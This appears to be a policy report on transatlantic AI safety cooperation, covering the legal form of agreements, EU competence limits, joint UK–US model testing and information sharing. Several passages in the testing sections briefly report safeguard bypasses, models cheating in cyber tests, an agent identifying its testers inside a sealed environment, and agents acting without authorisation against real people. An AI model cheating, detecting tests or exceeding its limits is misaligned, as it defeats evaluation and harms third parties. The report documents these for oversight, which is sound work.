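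A memorandum between CAISI and Germany's BSI might well qualify under the State Department's criteria, which include a text's importance to relations with another country and congressional or public interest in it. If it did, CAISI's parent department would have to send the text to the State Department within 15 days, and Congress would receive it with the next monthly report. The State Department would normally publish it within about four months. Congress would not get a vote. CAISI would not need a specific statute either, because in every explanation published through July 2026 the State Department based non-binding instruments on Article II alone.

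The rules are different for the NSA because the law's definition leaves out non-binding instruments made under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. A non-binding NSA arrangement with the BSI would therefore appear neither in the monthly reports nor on the State Department's website. The Congressional Research Service notes that some legal scholars suspect this exemption covers a considerable number of texts. The law also requires officials to write down binding oral agreements but has no similar explicit rule for non-binding ones, so two agencies could exchange warnings under an understanding that is never written down.

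Congress could also require the executive to submit an agreement to it before the agreement takes effect, as it has sometimes done through what the Congressional Research Service (2023) calls "report-and-wait" laws. Some of these laws let the text enter into force unless Congress disapproves it in time, while others require Congress to approve it. Executive agreements can take years to enter into force. The United States and Britain signed their agreement on access to electronic data for criminal investigations in October 2019, and it entered into force three years later, under a procedure that gave Congress time to disapprove it.

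### What California may sign

Article I, Section 10 of the US Constitution bars states from making treaties, and from making any "agreement or compact" with a foreign power without the consent of Congress. Courts have not applied the second ban to every arrangement. In 2020 a federal district court rejected the Trump administration's constitutional challenge to California's agreement with Quebec, which linked their markets for carbon-emission permits.

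A non-binding memorandum between the Californian office that receives AI incident reports and a European agency would therefore have a fair chance of surviving a court challenge, particularly if it covered only methods and published findings. The Case-Zablocki Act would not apply, because it covers only federal departments and agencies. California could not promise an export licence, a classified benchmark or a CAISI test. The more the state appeared to be conducting its own foreign policy, the easier it would be for the federal government to sue, and Trump has already issued an order against state AI laws.

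An agreement between the United States and Germany could weaken California's AI disclosure rules. In 2003 the Supreme Court struck down a California law that required insurers to disclose policies sold in Europe in the Nazi era, because the law conflicted with a federal policy of settling such claims through negotiation. The president had expressed that policy in executive agreements with Germany, Austria and France. Developers might make a similar argument against California's disclosure rules if a future executive agreement covered AI incidents. European officials who value those rules should check whether the text of such an agreement could have this effect.

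### What Berlin and Paris can promise without Brussels

Three provisions of EU law limit who may sign an agreement. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union reserves national security to the member states. Article 3(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union gives the EU alone the power to conclude an international agreement that may "affect common rules or alter their scope". The AI Act contains such rules, and its Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive powers to supervise and enforce the rules for general-purpose models.

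Germany or France could agree on its own with the United States to exchange intelligence about AI-assisted attacks, set rules for AI in its armed forces, or pay for joint research. The BSI or INESIA could also test a model with CAISI if the developer agreed. The AI Act does not forbid a national institute from examining a model that a company offers voluntarily.

Germany could not accept an American test as proof that a developer had met its duties under the AI Act, because only the Commission enforces those duties. It also could not exempt an American company from them, delay their effect, or promise to hand over what the AI Office had learned from a developer, which the act's confidentiality rule protects. Germany could not offer tariff or other trade concessions either, because Article 3(1) of the same treaty reserves them to the EU.

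Incident reports are harder to assign to either national or EU authority. If an AI agent broke into a German waterworks, the BSI could, on national security grounds, tell its American counterparts what its technicians found. But the developer's report to the AI Office about the same incident is part of the Commission's supervision, so a German promise to pass it on would need the Commission's cooperation. An agreement on incidents would therefore have to identify the source of each piece of information as well as its subject.

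A government cannot escape these limits just by citing national security. In a 2020 case about retaining telephone and internet data, the EU's Court of Justice held that a national-security purpose does not by itself make EU law inapplicable. The AI Act's exemption for security and defence would not help either, because a model that a company also sells to hospitals and banks remains subject to the act even if an intelligence service has tested it.

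Under Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Council, where the member states' ministers sit, must authorise negotiations for a binding agreement on matters that the AI Act covers. The European Parliament must consent before the Council can conclude the agreement. The Commission cannot avoid the Council just by choosing a non-binding text. In 2016 the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's decision to sign an addendum to a non-binding memorandum with Switzerland because the Council had not approved it. Technical staff at the AI Office can talk to CAISI, but a political memorandum between the EU and the United States needs the Council's approval.

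Article 3(2) does not bind Britain, because it is outside the EU. The British government could therefore sign a single agreement with the United States to recognise tests, exchange incident reports and restrict exports. This freedom is of limited use for recognising tests, because Britain has no statute on frontier models whose requirements an American test could satisfy. Nor could such an agreement exempt anyone, including British companies, from the AI Act when they sell in the EU.

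### What four recent texts promise

Four texts from 2026 show how European governments write about AI cooperation when they do not want to bind themselves.

Britain and Germany had issued a joint statement on advanced AI by the start of July, which the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce reproduces in full in *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*. The two governments undertake to share good practice in evaluation, including on cybersecurity, to align research priorities and to exchange expertise. They name UK AISI and a "German AI Safety and Security Institute" as partners, although Government Technology's *UK and Germany to work together on AI Security* describes Germany's capability as still being planned. Karsten Wildberger, the German digital minister, said the cooperation reflected Germany's EU membership and the AI Office's competences. By saying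 this, he avoided the problem of Article 3(2) but also ruled out much that a regulator might want from the partnership.

France and Germany promise each other even less on safety. In Augustusburg on 17 July, the Franco-German Ministerial Council (2026) agreed, in a three-sentence passage, that INESIA and its German counterpart would share good practice and build capability. On the same day the two governments signed a separate declaration of intent on fusion energy. They also announced a joint statement on AI safety and development, meant to complement EU and UN frameworks, according to MLex's *Franco-German AI security and development partnership announced* (2026). The council's conclusions are more specific about developing European frontier AI, an effort the two governments expected a third member state to join before the end of the summer.

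Canada and Germany signed a declaration of intent in Munich on 14 February. It focuses on computing infrastructure, research and its commercial use, and training, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). For safety research, it lists the work of LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit for "safe-by-design" AI, as a potential area for cooperation. Its main aim is to reduce dependence on foreign technology, which for both countries is largely American.

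The broadest text is the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, which Britain and Norway signed on 12 November. It covers computing, defence, testing and international rules. On safety, UK AISI and its counterpart AI Norway would exchange knowledge about the capabilities and risks of advanced systems, with the two national cybersecurity agencies involved. But the ministers commit only to "explore" collaboration in these areas. They state that the text creates no rights or obligations under international or domestic law, and that all cooperation depends on available resources.

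No court could enforce these commitments. The published safety provisions also contain no deadline, budget or number of joint tests, so a member of parliament trying to hold a minister to them would have little to measure. The texts can still help in a smaller way, because an official at UK AISI who wants to spend a month in Berlin can point to a minister's signed or published wish for such exchanges.

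### The Council of Europe's convention

The United States has signed one binding international treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the convention for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU were among the first signatories. The EU signed on its own behalf, and the Commission had argued that Article 3(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union gave the EU exclusive power to do so. The convention enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them by members of the Council of Europe. As of mid-2025, no signatory had ratified it.

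The convention would add little to the testing of frontier models. Its parties must ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but each can choose how to apply this to private companies. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. The Trump administration seems unlikely to ratify a text with duties on equality and non-discrimination, given NIST's instruction on "AI fairness".

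*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists the convention among efforts that many researchers consider insufficient, and proposes a much stronger treaty. States would have to require audits of models, security and company governance once training computation exceeded a certain amount, and a network of safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The proposal addresses the complaint that existing texts are vague, but a US government that rejects mandatory tests is very unlikely to give foreign institutes a say in stopping American training runs.

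### Speed against permanence

The British-German treaty shows how long a binding text can take. The governments signed it on 17 July 2025. The British government presented it to Parliament in January 2026 and the German government sent its bill to the Bundestag in February, but the two leaders did not complete ratification until 8 October 2026, according to the UK government's *Joint UK-Germany Statement* (2026). Between the signing and ratification, Mythos appeared and the June ban began and ended.

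In April 2026, about five months before the treaty's ratification was complete, the two economics ministries announced a first economic-security dialogue "under the framework" of the treaty (Department for Business and Trade, 2026). The later statement on AI safety also supports a partnership under the treaty. The governments can rewrite that statement at any time, but their ministers will keep meeting under the treaty.

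Technical numbers especially need to be easy to revise. Some researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues want to revise thresholds for training computation as often as every couple of months, and no parliament could ratify amendments at that pace. A treaty can leave such numbers to a committee or a technical annex, but then the part that matters most to developers is again a soft text.

Secrecy is a weaker reason to choose a non-binding instrument, because under American law it depends more on who signs and what the text contains than on whether the text is binding. Congress would see a qualifying CAISI memorandum, and so normally would the public, while a binding agreement with classified content can be kept from the public. Governments that want to exchange sensitive warnings should therefore first consider which agencies will exchange them.

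Critics of non-binding agreements fear that the next government will drop them, as happened with the Iran nuclear deal of 2015. The Obama administration treated the deal as a set of political commitments, and Trump abandoned it in 2018. But the AI partnership between Britain and Canada survived changes of government in both countries. Michelle Donelan and François-Philippe Champagne confirmed the original in 2024, according to the Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*. Their successors renewed it in October 2026. The new text, in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, adds work on common security standards and sensitive reporting through the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Officials in both countries still wanted the cooperation, which probably mattered more than its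 legal form.

Binding agreements do not always survive a change of government either. Trump has twice taken the United States out of the Paris climate agreement, which Obama had joined without a Senate vote. Under that agreement, however, a withdrawal takes effect only a year after notice. A similar clause on access to AI models would give a German agency a year to replace a model that Washington wanted to withdraw. But American negotiators would probably insist on a national security exception, which could cover a ban like the one of June 2026.

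## Joint testing of AI models

The American and British governments have tested frontier models together since 2024 under a memorandum of understanding. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, and Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, signed it on 1 April that year. The two governments' institutes have since published results on named models, so the partnership shows what joint testing involves and where it can fail.

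### The memorandum of April 2024

According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the two institutes intended to develop a common approach to testing, including methods, infrastructure and procedures, and to carry out at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model. They also intended to do technical research together, share information and consider exchanging staff. The partnership took effect immediately, according to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*.

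The promise of one joint test on a public model was modest, because anyone with an account can test such a model, whereas a government needs the developer's help to test a model before its release. UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* also lists shared access to models as part of the deal, but the official summary does not. Neither government could have promised much access, because the models belong to companies, and a company may give access to one institute and refuse it to the other.

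The institutes may share information only "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". Developers can therefore limit what is shared through the contracts they sign. If a company's contract with UK AISI made the details of a safeguard confidential, the British testers could not pass them to their American colleagues, even if both governments wanted them to.

### How two institutes test one model

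Joint testing depends on the developer granting access to its model. OpenAI gave CAISI (then called US AISI) and UK AISI access to o1 for a limited period before releasing it on 5 December 2024 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Neither institute could have required OpenAI to do this. A developer can refuse access altogether, or weaken a test less visibly by granting access late or providing an unfinished version. The version of o1 that the institutes received lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public version and had trouble using software tools, so the testers had to adapt their own programs to it.

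The institutes then agree on what to test. For o1 they chose three domains: cyberattacks, biology, and software and AI development. Both institutes worked on all three, with different tasks. The US institute brought in specialists from the NSA and CISA for the cyber tests and from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security for biology, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Secrecy can hinder cooperation even at this stage, because a specialist who knows how a real weapon works may not be free to tell a foreign colleague why a certain task matters.

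Each institute next tries its tests on a small set of tasks and checks the results by hand for faults that hold the model back for reasons unrelated to its ability. Staff correct the prompts and the test environment, run the full set, fix any remaining faults and run it again. In many of these tests the model works as an agent. The testers' software sends it a task and a list of tools, the model replies with a command, and the software runs the command on an isolated virtual computer and returns the output. This continues until the model solves the task or reaches a limit, which in the American cyber tests was 100 messages per attempt.

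The institutes compare their methods and discuss how to interpret the findings, as far as contracts and classification allow. They then show the findings to the developer. OpenAI saw the initial findings before it released o1, but neither institute could require it to make changes or delay the release.

The public sees the results last, and only in part. The overview of the o1 test appeared on 18 December, 13 days after the model's release. UK AISI withheld its biology results, so the only published findings in that domain are American. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), the developer's safety document, mentions that the two institutes had tested a version of the model but does not report what they found. A ministry deciding on launch day whether to use o1 would have known only that two governments had examined it.

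### The tests of late 2024

The first joint pre-deployment test examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. UK AISI announced the test on 19 November 2024, four weeks after Anthropic had released the model. The test covered the three domains later used for o1, as well as the model's safeguards, which the testers often got around. The safeguards result concerned the refusals built into the model, so it could not show how well Anthropic's whole service, including its monitoring and power to close accounts, would have coped with a determined user.

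For o1 the institutes used the upgraded Sonnet as one of several reference models. The table gives the main scores.

| Institute | Test | o1 | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AISI | 40 public cybersecurity challenges | 45% | 35% |
| UK AISI | Cyber tasks for a "technical non-expert" | 79% | 90% |
| UK AISI | Cyber tasks for a "cybersecurity apprentice" | 36% or 46% | 46% |
| US AISI | Improving a machine-learning model | 48% | 49% |
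| UK AISI | Software engineering | 50% | 67% |
| UK AISI | General reasoning | 57% | 58% |

In the cyber tests, a model passed a task if it succeeded in at least one of ten attempts. The scoring is generous because an attacker can also keep trying. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt has about a 65% chance of passing (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

In the American cyber tests, o1 solved 18 of 40 tasks (45%) and the best reference model solved 14 (35%). US AISI and UK AISI calculate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation across tasks by √(N − 1). For o1's score, this gives √(0.45 × 0.55 / 39), or about 8 percentage points. O1's 10-point lead is therefore not much larger than the standard error of its own score. The three cryptography tasks that only o1 solved are more informative than this lead.

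On the British cyber tasks, o1 had no lead. UK AISI had developed 32 of its 47 challenges privately, which makes it less likely that their solutions were in o1's training data. The model's score on the apprentice-level tasks is unclear because the technical report gives 46%, equal to the best reference model's, while NIST's overview gives 36%.

The institutes warned against reading their results as a judgement that o1 was safe or fit for release. They had little time and spent far less on each task than a person would have charged to do it. Users with more money and months to experiment would probably get better results from the model. The tests could show some of what o1 could do, but failure at a task was weak evidence that the model could never do it.

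### Safeguards and a Chinese model

Much of the joint work that developers described in 2025 was on safeguards. Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of its "constitutional classifiers", programs that detect and block attempts to bypass a model's restrictions. The institutes tested several versions on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. OpenAI had both institutes test its safeguards against biological misuse and look for security flaws in its products.

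This testing required deeper access than the o1 test. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic gave government researchers systems at several stages of development, configurations it never released, and internal security information. Anthropic changed its defences in response to their findings. That is probably the best evidence that joint testing makes models safer, although much of it comes from the companies and it cannot show how many weaknesses the testers missed.

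In July 2026, the institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had released the model on 16 July and planned to make its weights publicly downloadable by 27 July. The institutes published their assessment on 23 July, before that deadline, which was useful because nobody can recall weights once they are public. The test was close to the joint exercise on a publicly accessible model that the memorandum had promised in 2024.

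According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. The institutes also gave it 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The strongest models ran code of their own choosing through an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so with none. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

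Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, a result compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. The simulated network had no defenders and did not penalise actions that would normally set off an alarm, so success there does not show that the model could break into a well-guarded company. The institutes could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber capability on a single benchmark. They had also switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison is of what the models are capable of, and an ordinary user of the American ones would get less help.

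The 2026 tests of Claude Fable 5's safeguards are harder to assess. Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards, and the US government suspended foreign access to the model in June. Anthropic then trained a new classifier to block the method. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks it in over 99% of cases. It also says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The post does not name UK AISI as a tester.

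Anthropic does not give CAISI's methods or figures, so readers know the government's verdict only from the company whose product was tested. The 99% figure applies to one method of bypassing the safeguards and does not measure how the model would respond to undiscovered methods. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant. It also admits that the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

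### Whether the memorandum still operates

The 2024 memorandum is probably still in effect. Neither government appears to have announced its end, and the published summary gives no expiry date. On 19 March 2026 Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the British government, said that UK AISI has agreements with CAISI, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Her published answer does not name the memorandum, but the test of Kimi K3 four months later shows that the two institutes were still working together.

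On 18 September 2025, during Trump's state visit, the US and British governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, which covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing. According to the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025), the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership between the institutes. The clause on the institutes commits them to work on measurement and standards, improve their understanding of the most advanced models and exchange staff, but it does not mention safety or joint tests.

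The deal is not binding, and the governments tied it to trade. Under the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal*, it takes effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a wider economic agreement. The Trump administration suspended the deal in December 2025. The Washington Examiner's *US pauses 'historic' technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025) reports that, according to British officials, the Americans had been pressing for trade concessions outside technology. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, made resumption conditional on "substantial progress" in the trade talks, according to TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal*. In May 2026 a member of the House of Commons was still asking what progress the government had made in setting up the ministerial working group that the deal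 provides for (UK Parliament, 2026).

The suspension should not have affected the 2024 memorandum, because the later text expressly leaves existing agreements unchanged. The institutes therefore seem to be working under the memorandum's original terms, voluntarily and within the limits of national law and their contracts with developers. The memorandum's lack of any link to trade helped. Germany has even more reason than Britain to avoid such a link, because it has no trade concessions of its own to offer.

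### The American system that a European partner would join

CAISI has voluntary testing agreements with five developers. The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, and those with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI date from May 2026. CAISI has since renegotiated the two earlier agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

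These agreements let CAISI examine models before and after release. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none, because testers learn little about what a model could do if it refuses every dangerous request. CAISI can also test in classified settings. Experts from other American agencies may take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, but the announcement does not mention foreign institutes.

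A partnership with CAISI could give German testers methods and advice, but CAISI's contracts probably do not allow it to share a company's unreleased model. A German institute would therefore need its own agreements with developers, as UK AISI has. UK AISI announced a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft on 5 May 2026, the same day CAISI announced its own agreement with Microsoft.

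In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 added a second route, a voluntary review of up to 30 days before a covered frontier model goes to trusted partners. Under the order, developers may also ask the government whether a model is covered and help choose the trusted partners. The government must accept conditions on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.

The order's text is looser than Chatham House's description of it, which says that companies are asked to submit models for 30 days of testing before general release. A developer that offered three days would still be following the order, and trusted partners may get the model well before the public does. A European institute that became a trusted partner would therefore normally receive the model only after the US government's testing period.

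According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, the order divided testing among security agencies instead of giving CAISI the central role, reportedly because some officials wanted traditional national-security bodies to handle AI risks. This is a drawback for European institutes, whose established contacts are at CAISI. The order also covers only models with strong cyber capabilities. It would exclude a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking, though CAISI could still test that model under its own agreements.

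The White House did not publish the resulting framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, and that the companies that attended a White House meeting accepted the result. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that much of the industry also did not know who the trusted partners were. The order does not make the framework classified, so the White House could show it to an ally without publishing it.

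### The international network

The United States also works with other governments' testers in a network it founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany is represented only through the EU.

At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members replaced "AI Safety Institutes" in the network's name with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science". The new name is closer to the American government's vocabulary and describes the work fairly well. Britain became the network's coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. In February 2026 the members published a list of agreed practices and open questions for tests that are run and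 scored automatically. They continued this work in Seoul in July.

The network has also supported some joint testing. In July 2025, UK AISI reported on an international joint exercise in testing AI agents, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Such exercises help institutes find out whether they get the same result from the same test, but each institute still depends on developers for access to unreleased models.

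The United States describes its reasons for taking part differently. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI wants technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and intends to keep advocating for American interests in the network. These aims need not hinder a discussion of how many attempts a model should get at a task. They would matter more if members tried to turn the agreed practices into mandatory standards for developers.

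### What a second tester adds

Joint testing saves effort most clearly when institutes share software. UK AISI built a testing platform called Inspect and made it freely available, and the American institute used Inspect's agents for its cyber tests of o1. A new German institute could start with the same platform instead of building one. The American framework allows at most 30 days to test a model, and two institutes can run more tests in that time than one, which matters for an agency as small as CAISI.

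But institutes that share their methods also share their mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two institutes has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous capability. If their errors are independent, the probability that both miss it is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If they run the same test in the same way, the probability stays at 30%, and the second result only appears to confirm the first. Most real cases will be in between. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the probability is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 19.5%.

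The o1 test shows the benefit of each institute using its own tasks. o1 looked better than the models it was compared with on the American cyber tasks, but no better or somewhat worse on the British ones. Results from either institute alone would have given a misleading impression of how o1 compared with the other models.

Institutes that use the same tools are likely to make some of the same mistakes. UK AISI reported in 2026 that standard tests limit how much computing power an agent may use, and that models appear more capable when testers raise the limit. If two institutes both stopped their tests at 100 messages, they would understate a model's abilities in the same way. UK AISI also found models cheating in all of its cyber capability tests. In another experiment, an agent inside a supposedly sealed environment worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its operators.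 A model that can recognise a test might behave differently in it, and if several institutes use the same environment, the model may recognise all of their tests.

It therefore seems sensible for the institutes to share the platform, the scoring rules and the lessons from failed tests, while each writes some of its tasks privately. This takes more resources than full sharing and duplicates some work. Institutes also need to share what they learn about containment. During a routine cyber test in 2026, UK AISI's agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations, and the institute then tightened the security of its test environment. A partner using a similar environment would want to hear about such a failure within hours.

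Joint testing is easier to justify as a way to save effort than as a way to build trust. Two years of joint work did not secure Britain's access to every important model. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to UK AISI, although comparable American organisations had received it, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The Financial Times, the article's source, called it the first major model kept from the institute before launch. Anthropic gave no public explanation. UK AISI could still examine the model after its release, but by then, as eWeek points out, it was too late for Anthropic to change the safeguards before launch.

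Observers disagreed about what this meant. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy institute, saw it as the start of a lasting change and thought it "unserious" for Britain to rely on UK AISI's access for more than another two years. The British government pointed out that UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release at about the same time. That reply is fair, since one withheld model does not establish a policy. But the block on early access that the Trump administration lifted in October suggests the decision may not have been Anthropic's alone. Chatham House had argued in July that excluding foreign institutes weakens the shared evidence governments would need in a crisis, without making the United States better prepared for one.

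Ed Newton-Rex, a British campaigner on AI and creators' rights, concluded that an institute that depends on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. A British law could require a company to submit a model for testing before selling it in Britain, but it could not force the US government to let the model leave the country.

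## Exchanging information and reporting incidents

An institute that cannot obtain a model can still learn from a partner that has tested it. Governments can also warn each other about software flaws, attacks and accidents without sending a model abroad. But they have to choose the recipients carefully, because a report on how an AI agent got into one hospital's network would help attackers as well as other hospitals trying to defend themselves.

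### What governments could exchange

Thurnherr (2025) examines what the British and American institutes should share with the other members of the international network of testing institutes in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*. For each kind of information, she considers whether a leak would help someone build more capable models or misuse existing ones, and whether the information belongs to a company. She weighs these concerns against the benefits of sharing: wider agreement about the risks, more trust between governments, and partners who can do more of the work themselves.

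Under one proposal, institutes in a network of AI safety institutes would share some information by default, including standards for tests and risk management, definitions of an AI incident, testing software such as UK AISI's Inspect, and lessons about running an institute. They would decide case by case whether to share early research, forecasts of model capabilities, detailed test methods, and test results for models on the market, including results from before their release. By default, they would not give the network test results for unreleased models, access to those models, companies' trade secrets, or reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, but they could still share these with a single trusted ally.

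Each additional recipient increases the chance that a document leaks. Suppose, for illustration, that each recipient has an independent 2% chance of leaking it. If an institute sends the document to all nine other members of the network, the probability of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17%. That risk is acceptable for a scoring rule but may be far too high for prompts that get a model to explain how to make a pathogen.

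The table applies this reasoning to the main kinds of information. Thurnherr does not treat software flaws or threat intelligence (knowledge about attackers and their methods) separately, so those rows extend her scheme.

| Information | Benefit | Danger | Suitable recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test standards and software | Institutes can compare results and avoid duplicate work | Everyone may repeat the same mistakes | The whole network, usually the public too |
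| Detailed tests of dangerous capabilities | A partner can repeat the test | The tasks may show an attacker how to draw out the capability | One trusted partner at a time |
| Results shared before release | A partner can prepare its defences | The developer may lose trade secrets and stop cooperating | Partners the developer has approved |
| Results shared after release | Ministries and companies can judge the model | Attackers learn which capabilities to look for | The network, with a summary for the public |
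| Flaws in software or safeguards | Operators can close them | Attackers can use them before the repair | The maker, then cybersecurity agencies, then the public |
| Threat intelligence | Defenders can recognise an attack | The sender may expose its sources | Agencies with security clearance, with a reduced version for operators |
| Incident reports | Victims can investigate, and others can avoid the same failure | Attackers learn a developer's weak points | The affected country at once, others in less detail |

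The British and American institutes' assessment of Kimi K3 fits the scheme well. It contained results for a model already on the market, and the institutes published it. Thurnherr would judge the release of such results case by case. Publishing probably posed little risk to the institutes' relations with Moonshot, but an equally frank report on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic might have led that company to deny them early access to its next one.

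The scheme fits the incidents of 2026 less well. Thurnherr was thinking of attacks on AI companies, where a detailed report could show a thief how to steal a model. In 2026, companies' own agents broke into other people's systems. If an institute withheld a report of such an incident, it would protect the developer but harm the victim. A better solution is to divide the report. The affected country needs to know the time of the attack, the systems involved and the traces the agent left. It usually doesn't need to know how the agent escaped from its test environment, which is the part a thief would want. Thurnherr's proposal allows for this, since she suggests that less detailed reports could go to the network.

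Her advice also depends on conditions that have changed. She assumes that the British and American institutes know more than the other members and rely on companies' goodwill, and she expects the calculation to change if governments can compel companies to share information. The EU is a member of the network, and its AI Office can now compel companies to share information about models sold in the EU. If the American institute withholds a result from the AI Office, the office may simply ask the developer for it later.

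Some information is safe to share but not worth the effort. Thurnherr points out that collecting and sorting information takes time and money, and that an institute may find it hard to change a research plan that several partners have adopted. Both problems would burden CAISI, which has a small budget and no permanent director.

At the Paris meeting of November 2026, the signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in standard formats and collect them in a common public repository, according to ABC Color. A German hospital group, for example, could then compare models without interpreting a different kind of report from each institute. The repository's value will depend on how much the institutes and developers classify as sensitive.

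### Five Eyes channels and the routes open to Germany and France

Sensitive warnings need a route that both sides already trust. The Five Eyes partnership grew out of a 1946 British-American agreement on signals intelligence, and its members have secure networks, liaison officers and common rules for handling secrets. Britain and Canada renewed their partnership on AI security in October 2026. Its text, reproduced in The St Kitts Nevis Observer, provides for better information-sharing, "including through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". It also provides for regular exchanges on frontier capabilities, emerging risks and test methods, without tying these to the intelligence channels. This division seems sensible, because testers who want to compare scoring rules should not need a security clearance.

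Germany and France are outside the Five Eyes, but they can receive classified American information through NATO or through direct contacts between intelligence services. An American analyst can often send a warning to London or Ottawa routinely, while a warning to Berlin is more likely to need a separate decision. If attackers are already using a software flaw, a few days' delay can make a warning about it worthless.

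Britain also cannot simply relay what it learns, because intelligence services share information on condition that the recipient does not pass it on without the sender's consent. If the NSA told its British counterpart that an unreleased model could break into German factory controllers, the British could not tell the BSI unless the Americans agreed. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court gave weight to the same rule in 2016, when it let the government withhold a list of NSA search terms from a parliamentary inquiry, partly because disclosing it without American consent could have damaged intelligence cooperation.

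Much of what a defender needs is not classified. In November 2023, the BSI and its French counterpart joined the British and American cybersecurity agencies and others in publishing guidelines for developing AI systems securely. For unclassified warnings that are too sensitive to publish, cybersecurity agencies already use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels for how widely recipients may share information. A red label restricts a message to its individual recipients, while a green one allows them to share it within their professional community. CAISI and the BSI could adopt these labels for AI warnings without negotiating anything new.

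Agencies can also produce an unclassified version of a secret warning by removing everything except the names of the affected products and the fix. An agreement could call for the sending agency to prepare such a version of each urgent warning. This takes work, and an intelligence service will sometimes decide that even naming the product reveals too much.

### Confidential information under Article 78

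The AI Act limits what European regulators may send to Washington. Article 78 requires the Commission and national authorities to protect the trade secrets, source code and security-related information they obtain under the act. Paragraph 5 allows them to exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities" of other countries where necessary, but only if the two sides have a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection.

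The AI Office and the US government do not appear to have announced such an arrangement. It is also unclear which American body could sign one, because CAISI is not a regulator. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports from AI developers, has a better claim to be a regulatory authority, but it is a state agency with no experience testing models. A 2007 agreement between the EU and the United States protects classified information, but most of what a developer tells the AI Office is a business secret, which the agreement does not cover.

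American law has a similar barrier. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose companies' confidential business information unless the law authorises them to. A CAISI scientist who emailed details of a developer's unpublished safeguards to a colleague in Brussels could therefore face prosecution.

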